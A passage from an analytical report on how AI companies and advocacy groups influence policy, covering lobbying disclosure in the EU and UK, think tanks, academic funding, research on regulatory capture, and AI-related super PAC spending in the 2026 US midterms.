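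The European Union publishes less about money than the United States does, but more about meetings. Organisations that lobby the EU's institutions sign up to its Transparency Register, where they estimate their yearly spending within a range and list the laws that interest them. European Commissioners, their close advisers and Members of the European Parliament must publish their meetings with lobbyists, and the Commission's managers have had to do so since January 2025. Europeans can therefore often find out which official a company met, which Americans usually can't.

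Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, used the register in October 2025 to estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year lobbying the EU. Their estimate for 2023 was €113 million. As in Washington, these figures cover every subject the companies lobby on.

Public records of meetings between companies and officials usually reveal little about what the company asked for. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), Time's Billy Perrigo used freedom-of-information requests to obtain a document that OpenAI had sent to EU officials. In it, OpenAI argued that the EU's AI Act should not treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation at the time. A company can want regulation in general and oppose a particular rule, but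 voters had heard only the general position until Perrigo's article.

National governments negotiate EU laws too, and each has its own disclosure rules. If a company lobbies ministers in Paris or Berlin, that may not appear in EU records. The UK's lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so an AI company's own staff can lobby ministers without registering. UK ministers publish lists of their meetings, usually with a few words on what each was about.

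### Trade associations and non-profits

Companies often lobby through trade associations, which can take positions that a member would rather not defend in its own name. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI issues in 2025, more than any single company, according to Public Citizen. Rivals can also belong to the same association, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025.

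An association has to report its lobbying spending like any other lobbying organisation. It must name any member that pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and helps to direct it, but not members that only pay dues. A company with its own lobbyists must also include in its reported total the part of its dues that the association spent on lobbying. Most of the money is therefore on record somewhere, but outsiders can't see how the members settled on a position or which of them objected.

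Non-profits can hide more. A politically active non-profit such as Build American AI, the advertising arm of the Leading the Future network, files a yearly tax return that shows its income, its spending and the grants it made, but the public version leaves out the donors' names. With the usual extension, a group that spent money on the 2026 midterms can also wait until November 2027 to file, a year after the vote.

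The source of the money sometimes becomes public anyway. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Facebook had funded the American Edge Project, a non-profit whose advertisements against antitrust bills featured small-business owners and other local voices. Donors may also identify themselves, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI regulation. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both use this kind of organisation.

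### Advertising and paid influencers

Lobbying figures can entirely omit spending on advertising aimed at the public. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (Alliance for Justice, 2025) explains that speeches, articles and campaigns that ask voters to contact their representatives do not count as lobbying contacts. In an example from the House guidance, a company that wants a new road hires one firm to help plan the campaign and another to place advertisements urging citizens to write to Congress. Under the standard method, the company reports the cost of the plan but not the cost of the advertising space. An AI company could therefore spend ten times as much on such advertising space as on lobbyists and leave it out of its reported total.

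Election law requires advertisements that support or oppose a candidate to name their sponsor. The name may not help much if the sponsor is a new group nobody has heard of. An online advertisement about AI policy that mentions no candidate may face no federal reporting requirement, although some platforms keep public archives of political advertising.

Paid influencers are even harder to spot, because their posts look like personal opinion. In the United States, people paid to recommend a product must tell their audience, but federal election rules impose no such general duty on people paid to post about politics. In August 2025 Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that a programme funded by a secretive Democratic-aligned group had offered influencers up to $8,000 a month, with contracts that restricted what they could reveal about it. The programme had nothing to do with AI, but an AI company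 or an AI safety group could legally set up something similar. Nobody can estimate how common this is in AI policy, because the known cases are only those that journalists have uncovered.

### Think tanks and policy fellows

Think tanks supply legislators with research, witnesses and sometimes draft rules. American ones don't have to name their donors, though many do. The Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, examined 50 leading US foreign policy think tanks in *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025). It rated nine as fully transparent about their funding, 23 as partly transparent and 18 as revealing nothing. Technology think tanks may differ.

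Funding can go unnoticed even when it is fully disclosed. Politico reported in 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and that RAND staff had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had listed the grants on its own website, but few people following the order would have thought to look there.

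Fellowships place outside specialists in government offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, pays fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies on AI and other technologies. Horizon says its funders play no part in choosing or placing the fellows. Technology companies have paid for fellows too. Politico found in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a group of AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society.

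Some influence goes unnoticed more because people fail to recognise it than because anyone has concealed it. When a company helps to pay for a fellow in a senator's office, it does not report the gift as lobbying, and a constituent who meets the fellow sees only a member of the senator's staff. The office may still badly need someone who understands machine learning, and the fellow can be scrupulously independent.

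### Industry money in universities

The best-known study of company funding for AI academics is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla. It compares the methods of large technology companies with those of the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that both industries funded academics to improve their public image, influence which questions researchers asked, and find sympathetic experts they could promote.

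"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the CVs of 135 computer science professors working on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. For 52 of them, it couldn't determine whether a technology company had provided funding. Of the other 83, 48 (58%) had received a grant, fellowship or similar support from at least one of 14 large technology companies. In a smaller group who had written about AI ethics, 32 of 33 had some financial tie to the industry, counting past jobs, internships and other links as well as grants.

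These figures show that the ties are common, at least at four elite universities, but not that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Barnes and Bero (1998) tested that more directly for tobacco. They examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke and found that 94% of those by authors with industry links concluded it was harmless, against 13% of the others. Abdalla and Abdalla have no equivalent result for AI. Their definition of a tie also counts a summer internship the same as a large research grant, although the grant gives a company much more leverage.

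Later work suggests that the industry's role has grown. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahba and Neil Thompson reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Abdalla and new colleagues found that industry's presence among authors in language processing grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022.

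A less sinister explanation for the same figures is that companies own most of the computing power AI research requires, and they pay well. Whatever the cause, a legislator who wants an expert on frontier models without ties to the industry has few people to choose from.

Academic journals usually ask authors to declare their funding, so much of this information exists, but it isn't always disclosed when academics advise policymakers in Washington. Witnesses at House committee hearings must disclose relevant federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but they don't have to list research grants from companies.

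### Moving between companies and government

People who move between government and industry take contacts and inside knowledge with them. This movement, often called the revolving door, is partly on record. Lobbyists must list the senior federal posts and congressional jobs they held in the previous 20 years, but GAO found that many had not fully done so. Former senior officials also face limits on lobbying their old colleagues, typically for one or two years.

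A former official can avoid both rules by giving advice instead of lobbying. Public Citizen reports that Rich Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, now runs a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition in discussions at PJM, the electricity market operator for all or part of 13 states. Those discussions affect how data centres get power, but they don't count as federal lobbying, so the coalition's lobbying reports don't cover them.

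People also move from industry into government. Campaign Legal Center's *Former Lobbyists Now Have Unlimited Access to Lead the Agencies They Lobbied* (2026) counted at least 47 former lobbyists serving in, or nominated for, senior executive posts in April 2026. The count covers every industry and doesn't separate out those who had worked on AI. The clearest AI example is David Sacks, a venture investor who became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. The White House published ethics waivers that let Sacks work on AI policy while keeping some investments. Later that year the New York Times counted at least 449 holdings with ties to AI belonging to Sacks and his investment firm. Sacks rejected the newspaper's suggestion of a conflict of interest, a dispute that was possible only because the government had published the waivers.

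In Britain, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. The committee that reviewed such appointments published its advice, which included a ban on lobbying the government for either company until two years after he left office. Similar moves by junior staff attract far less attention. A policy adviser who leaves a ministry or a congressional office for an AI company may announce it on LinkedIn, but nobody keeps a complete list of these moves.

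### What only the companies know

Officials who regulate AI often have to rely on the companies for basic facts. The leading companies test new models for months before release, use some of them internally in the meantime, and decide which results to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long reports on the risks of their new models, often with unflattering results, and much of what they disclose goes beyond what the law requires. But outsiders can't easily tell what a voluntary report leaves out.

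Secrecy about unreleased models gives a company influence, though it isn't lobbying. A legislator who is deciding whether these models need regulation can't easily judge the danger without knowing what they can do. Much of the secrecy has ordinary reasons. A company has to protect its research from competitors, and publishing details of how a model could help with a cyberattack would be dangerous.

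Governments have begun to demand some of this information, but the public may never see it. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and reportedly sought documents about safety incidents.

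Employees are another possible source, but they usually have to sign confidentiality agreements. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The following month 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

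On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). By Korbak's account, the company objected to how Korbak communicated with the outside evaluator METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

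Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. An outsider would need to know what the researchers passed on and what their instructions were to judge between them, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence. The dismissals may also make other employees more cautious about talking to outside evaluators, even if OpenAI never intended that. Evaluators such as METR depend on those conversations to find out what unreleased models can do.

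## How money and expertise can shape policy

A lobbying report shows what a company spent and which bills it followed, but not whether the company changed anything. To find that out, we need to know how influence works and what officials would have done without it. Most research on these questions covers older industries such as railways, electricity and tobacco.

### Regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation, and that officials design and run it mostly to benefit the industry rather than to protect the public. A government can keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, fix prices and pay subsidies, which firms can't easily do for themselves. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and money.

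One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking freight from the railways. States with better roads allowed heavier lorries, which makes sense if the aim was to protect the roads. But limits were also higher where more farmers owned lorries and where the railways had less business to lose.

In *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó defines capture narrowly as a regulated monopoly manipulating the agency that is supposed to control it, and broadly as special interests affecting any kind of government intervention. Critics of AI policy mostly use the broad sense, because they complain about legislatures and the White House as much as about regulators. Capture in this sense is easy to allege, since almost any successful lobbying would count.

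Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a stricter definition in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They count a policy as capture only if it both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Their definition also covers rules that are too weak, whereas Stigler concentrated on rules that shut out competitors.

People disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, protecting privacy and encouraging innovation. Someone who cares most about innovation may think a weak law serves the public interest and not see it as regulatory capture.

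Groups other than technology companies might also capture a regulator. Ball points out that AI threatens lawyers, health-care providers, educators and media companies, any of whom might try to use an AI regulator to protect themselves. Relying on general law, as Dickinson prefers, would leave less to capture. But some companies also want no new rules, so this approach could give them what they would otherwise have lobbied for.

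### Power over decisions, agendas and beliefs

The political theorist Steven Lukes described three kinds of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). A group can win an open dispute, keep an option off the agenda so that the dispute never happens, or shape what people want so that nobody thinks to ask for the option.

Influence is easiest to observe when one side wins a dispute, because we can compare what each side asked for with what it got. In 2021 Google asked the EU to make clear that its AI Act would not cover open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. The final law exempted many open-source systems, though not those it classes as high-risk. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, cite this as a case of a company using open source to reduce regulation. But non-profits and independent programmers also wanted an exemption, so the EU might have granted one even if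 Google hadn't asked.

Power over the agenda may leave no record. Lukes drew on the political scientist Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, which depended heavily on a single company, US Steel, waited until 1962. Crenson found that US Steel had done little to oppose controls in Gary. Local politicians expected the company to object, so they avoided the subject for years. A lobbying register would have recorded almost none of this influence.

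The proposal to pause the development of more powerful AI models may be an example. At a Senate hearing in 2023, subcommittee chairman Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach (2026) analysed this hearing and five others from 2023 and 2024 in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Leach argues that industry witnesses presented AI as inevitable, and that senators then treated limits on its development as unrealistic.

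The pause wasn't entirely off the agenda, since two witnesses at the same hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter calling for one. Blumenthal may also just have been making an accurate prediction about Congress. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but counts ten industry representatives and gives the total as 16 in one place and 21 in another. If 21 is right, fewer than half came from the industry.

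Power over what people want is the hardest kind to prove. Leach says that senators took up "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies must lead in AI to protect American values, from industry witnesses. But in Leach's examples, Senator Chris Coons was already worried at the first hearing about AI that reinforced Chinese Communist values. The chief executive who warned against copying China's approach spoke at the fifth, so Coons can't have got the idea from that testimony.

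*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a similar belief among policymakers in many countries that removing safety oversight will make their country more secure by helping it dominate AI. If companies persuaded officials of this against the officials' own interests, it would be a good example of Lukes's third kind of power. But officials have their own reasons to worry about China, so to show that companies shaped their views, a researcher would have to know what the officials would otherwise have wanted. Critics of Lukes object that this lets researchers decide what other people's real interests are.

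### What AI policy experts report

Wei and colleagues asked people who work on AI policy how companies influence it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and researchers, six with American think tanks, campaign groups and funders, and four with policy specialists in the EU and the UK. One interview was with a group, so they spoke to slightly more than 17 people. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

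The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, and asked which mattered most in AI policy and whether any were missing. The answers included:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning officials that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories in ways that steer their research |
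| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture firm's promise to fund candidates who oppose regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of bodies that set technical standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Many industry submissions to a government consultation |

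In this list, agenda-setting mostly means influencing how officials think about a problem. One congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Another expert worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the agenda for later laws.

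Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared that the rules would be too weak, or that there would be none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that this applied to AI. One said that legal barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

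These counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting could top the list because it is powerful, or because almost anything a company tells an official can count as agenda-setting. Showing people a list of channels may also make them think of examples they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. The experts weren't a random sample, and some worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention. The interviews are from early 2024, more than a year before Leading the Future launched, so experts might rank donations higher today.

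In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for these channels in news coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The most common justification for companies' behaviour, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

How often a mechanism appeared depended heavily on which articles were read. The study used 25 articles from a collection that researchers had assembled because it seemed relevant to capture, and 75 from a more systematic search of Reuters coverage around international AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people coded each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they did not agree on a single mechanism before discussing it.

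Birhane and colleagues also define capture very broadly. They count companies breaking copyright or privacy law, which may be wrong but doesn't necessarily influence what the law says. They call capture an emergency, but they also state that they can't tell from their data whether any mechanism affected regulation, so the study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as a measure of how well they work.

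### Information as a subsidy

Companies can influence officials by doing work for them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. A legislator may care about 20 issues but have enough staff to work seriously on five. A lobbyist who supplies facts, draft amendments and a list of likely supporters makes it easier to work on a sixth. The legislator then spends time on something the lobbyist's client cares about, without having changed their mind.

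Officials who work on AI especially need this help, because people at the companies have much of the relevant knowledge. A source that Dickinson cites describes existing agencies as lacking the authority, expertise and resources to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively. Such agencies have to ask the industry for guidance.

Suppose an official has a week to decide which models a safety law should cover. The draft covers any model that took more than a certain amount of computing power to train. A company's engineer explains, correctly, that ordinary models will soon pass this threshold, and offers wording that sets it ten times higher. The official has no time to find another expert, so the official accepts. The new wording spares small developers a pointless burden and also exempts the company's current model.

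The engineer has helped the official, because the old threshold was too low. The change could also be regulatory capture, if the new threshold exempts the company's current model and that model is dangerous enough to need regulation. To find out, someone would have to work out which models the new threshold exempts and how risky they are, and an official who needed the engineer's help could not do that in a week.

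A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing on cryptocurrency. The witnesses included former government experts on cybercrime who now worked for a crypto exchange. These experts gave legislators useful information along with points that suited the company.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to research and test their models. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* treats this as evidence that companies had persuaded the government to let industry expertise lead regulation. But the government can't test an unreleased model unless the company provides access, so the agreements may also have made officials less dependent on what the companies told them. One way to judge would be to see whether the government published results that the companies disliked.

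Hiring its own engineers would make an agency less dependent on companies, but it could also change the agency's goals. The staffer who described the crypto hearing also said that technical staff in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme regulation less likely. This may be because they prevent mistakes or because they share the industry's assumptions.

### Who supplies evidence to regulators

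US federal agencies must normally invite and consider public comments when they propose a rule, and they also ask for comments before deciding whether to act. If companies dominate by supplying more information than anyone else, these comments should show it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 40 consultations on AI by ten federal agencies.

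The consultations received 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed comments under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and unusable files, which left 2,664. They used a language model to find every source the comments cited, then sorted these into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for length because longer comments cite more sources.

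In comments of the same length, companies cited fewer sources than every other type of organisation. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as companies, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research, which universities cited about eight times as often as companies did. Companies mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources as companies did, so some of the industry's legal arguments may reach agencies through its associations.

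Many organisations cited their own work, and 38 commenters, 5% of the total, made more than half of all such citations. Of the 38, 13 were civil society groups, ten were companies, nine were universities and six were trade associations. An agency that relied on these comments could end up with a narrow range of evidence, but companies would be only part of the reason.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies overwhelming regulators with information through comments alone. The result counts against the simplest version of the complaint, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. A company that describes how its own unreleased model behaves may cite nothing and still tell the agency something nobody else knows. A university could also cite a paper written at Google. And companies can put their case in private meetings, which the study doesn't cover.

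Agency officials could look up the court rulings and research papers cited in a comment and check whether they supported it. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed. Preprints let an agency see new findings early but leave it with more checking to do. Tran and colleagues also mention a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

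But agencies can consider evidence without acting on it. Another study that Tran and colleagues describe covered 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, perhaps to protect the rule from a legal challenge. Tran and colleagues could not test whether evidence affected the outcomes of AI consultations, because many of the 40 they studied have not led to a regulation.

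### Safety work as an argument against oversight

Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety and privacy technology to avoid regulation or influence its content. The idea comes from the law professor Tim Wu, who showed in 2003 how the designers of file-sharing networks wrote software to get around copyright law.

Some technology helps companies avoid existing laws. Privacy laws usually apply to data about identifiable people, so a company that encrypts the data, trains a model on users' own devices or generates artificial data can argue that those laws no longer apply. In its 2021 comments on the EU's AI Act, Google argued that prioritizing privacy technology would make it hard to show that a system met the draft law's requirements for training data. Protecting people's privacy this way could therefore also make it harder for regulators to see what a company is doing.

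Other safety work may influence laws that don't exist yet. The main example is evaluations, the tests companies run to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. Several companies have promised to add safeguards if a model reaches certain levels of capability, and say their tests are rigorous enough to detect this. But when legislators propose binding rules, companies point out that the science of evaluation is still young. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think these two arguments support each other, because the tests are treated as good enough to justify self-regulation but too immature for a law until more research is done, some of it funded by the companies.

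The two positions are consistent, though. A company can revise its own policy in a month when a test turns out to be flawed, but a legislature might take years to change a law. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but not a good reason to oppose a law that requires companies to test their models and lets a regulator update the methods. If a company also opposed such a law, its real concern would probably not be the immaturity of the science.

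Officials sometimes adopt a company's description of its own safety work. Anthropic developed a method called Constitutional AI, in which an AI model checks outputs against written principles during training. According to Yew and Judge, European Parliament documents about a system that used this method stated that the method "ensures" the AI follows its rules. No training method can guarantee that, and an official who believed the claim might see less need for outside checks.

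Encryption can keep messages private and also reduce a company's legal duties. Yew and Judge argue that officials should ask about both effects, even when a company is completely sincere about safety. They don't claim that these technologies fail to protect people, or that companies always develop them to avoid regulation.

### Why spending doesn't prove influence

Comparing what companies spent on lobbying with what they got can be badly misleading, because companies spend most when they feel threatened. Suppose they fight ten bills that each have an 80% chance of passing, cutting the chance to 50%, and ignore 100 other bills that each have a 5% chance. On average, five bills from each group will pass. Because the bills they fought pass at a much higher rate, lobbying will appear to help bills pass, even though it stopped an average of three.

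Donations can create the opposite error. If a donor gives only to legislators who already oppose regulation, nearly all of them will vote the donor's way, so the money will appear to have influenced their votes even if it changed none. It may still have helped them win their seats, which is a separate effect. A study of votes alone could also miss the effect of lobbying if, as Hall and Deardorff's theory holds, lobbying changes how hard allies work on an issue.

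A good test of whether lobbying changes policy would start with what officials wanted before anyone lobbied them. It would compare similar officials or bills that received different amounts of lobbying for reasons unrelated to the likely result. It would count the resources on both sides and include proposals that never reached a vote. It would also check what happened after a law passed, since a company that loses in the legislature can still win weak enforcement.

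For a study published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that was asking 191 congressional offices for meetings. They randomly chose whether each request described the attendees as local constituents or as donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. This is strong evidence that donating helps people get meetings, but the experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed policy.

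Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had worked for a US senator and found that their revenue fell by about 24% when the senator left office. The lobbyists still had the same expertise, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. But clients can overpay for connections, so the drop in revenue doesn't show how much those connections influenced policy.

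None of the AI studies described above measures whether influence changed an outcome, so they can't show how AI policy would differ if the companies had spent nothing.

### What research on other issues has found

The best-known study of unequal influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It covers 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, Gilens and Page estimated the views of people with middle incomes and of people at the 90th income percentile, and recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it. They checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

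"Testing Theories of American Politics" found that the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on US policy after accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Affluent people and organised groups, especially business groups, had a substantial independent effect. Many readers concluded that the rich and big business run the country.

Critics pointed out that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same policies. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) also argued that the statistical model explained little of what happened and could make middle-income people look less influential than they were. Gilens has replied that ordinary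 people are still in a weak position if they get what they want only when richer people want it too. Both sides can accept the figures, because they disagree mostly about whether people have influence when they get what they want by agreeing with those who prevail.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues took a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington and followed each for up to four years. The side with more money was only slightly more likely to win. One reason is that large organisations often opposed each other, or had allies with few resources, so most disputes weren't between a rich side and a poor one.

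The side defending existing policy had a much bigger advantage, and on most of the issues policy did not change. Existing policy may reflect earlier victories by wealthy groups, so Baumgartner and colleagues did not conclude that money is harmless. They also found that the issues lobbyists work on differ from those the public cares about most. Their sample could include only issues that someone was lobbying on, so it would have missed a case like air pollution in Gary.

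Both studies use data that end in the early 2000s, and an industry as new and fast-growing as AI may behave differently. If existing policy still has an advantage, it helps companies that oppose a federal safety law but hinders those that want Congress to override state laws, because that requires Congress to act. Campaigners who want Congress to ban superintelligence face the same obstacle.

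## What election spending achieved in 2026

The US midterm elections of November 2026 are the best-documented test of whether AI-related political spending gets results. Super PACs must report what they spend for or against each candidate, so anyone can compare that spending with who won, whereas lobbying leaves no such record.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). That was a large sum for a new industry, but it was equal to about 2% of the advertising in all House and Senate races, which The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) put at over $4 billion. The AI groups concentrated their spending on a few contests.

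### Leading the Future, Public First and Meta

When Leading the Future started in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would spend $100 million supporting candidates in both parties who were friendly to the AI industry and opposing politicians it saw as holding the industry back. The group wants one set of light national rules that would override state AI laws. A lead committee collects most of the money and passes it to Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Another committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October for candidates who favour data centres.

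Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker run by the researcher Molly White, puts the network's total at $80.8 million. But the network claimed in April to have raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and Campaign Legal Center (2026) put the total at over $125 million in a complaint it filed in May. The complaint lists $50 million from the firm Andreessen Horowitz and another $50 million from its two founders. These may be the same gifts counted twice, because without the firm's $50 million the list adds up to $75.1 million, the amount White's tracker records for the lead committee.

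Public First began a few months later as a rival and supports tighter rules. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It has a lead committee, a super PAC for each party, and a parent non-profit called Public First Action. The non-profit said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that.

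Anthropic gave its money to Public First Action on condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The network's Democratic arm had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million from Public First Action, according to filings collected in *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (Transformer, 2026). Apart from Anthropic, Public First Action's donors are mostly anonymous, so it is largely unclear who paid for the election advertisements. Anthropic's condition keeps its own money out of campaigns, but its gift can still free other donors' money for elections by covering the non-profit's educational work.

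Citation Needed's *Public First* lists nearly $3.2 million in personal gifts from Anthropic staff, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. But a voter who wanted to know who was paying for election advertisements would have learned more about Leading the Future's funders than about Public First's.

Meta funded its own committees. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), and set up other committees for particular states. An independent tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, found in June that Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million and that the two largest, with $65 million between them, were dormant. Michigan Public reported that Google and Meta were also jointly backing another super PAC. Much of this money was for state politics, so totals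 for congressional races exclude it.

### A method borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent it against candidates who wanted strict crypto rules, and rewarded allies in both parties. It quickly took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, lost his seat in 2024.

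Most of the advertising that AI groups paid for doesn't mention AI, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*. Similarly, Semafor's *The year tech started losing* observed that crypto's advertisements don't try to persuade voters that crypto matters. This makes sense if the aim is to win the seat, since the advertisements will then discuss whatever moves voters, and the candidate knows who paid for them even if the voters don't.

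An election victory is weak evidence of what the public wants from AI policy. If an advertisement about immigration helps elect someone who favours light AI rules, the voters haven't endorsed those rules.

### Not all the money opposed regulation

AI election money funded both sides of the debate over regulation, although critics sometimes describe it as a single effort to prevent regulation. By late June 2026, groups that favour stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million, while groups that favour lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

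That lead came from a single New York primary, where supporters of regulation had spent $19 million and opponents $8 million. Across all other contests, opponents had outspent supporters by about $14 million to $9 million.

The balance also shifted during the year. In an early count by Transformer, the side favoring lighter rules led by $8.15 million to $3.56 million. Citation Needed's *Networks*, which covers only the two main networks, later listed $24.7 million for Leading the Future and $20.8 million for Public First. Leading the Future eventually reached $37.6 million, while Public First had spent $23.3 million by October. Leading the Future also had far more left to spend. At the end of June, its lead committee held $31.5 million, while Public First's three super PACs held about $2.1 million in total, according to figures in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

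Industry opponents of strict rules had more money overall, but the other side had enough to respond. Public First may not count as opposition to vested interests, since its best-known funder is an AI company. White told Michigan Public that the contest mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The early primaries

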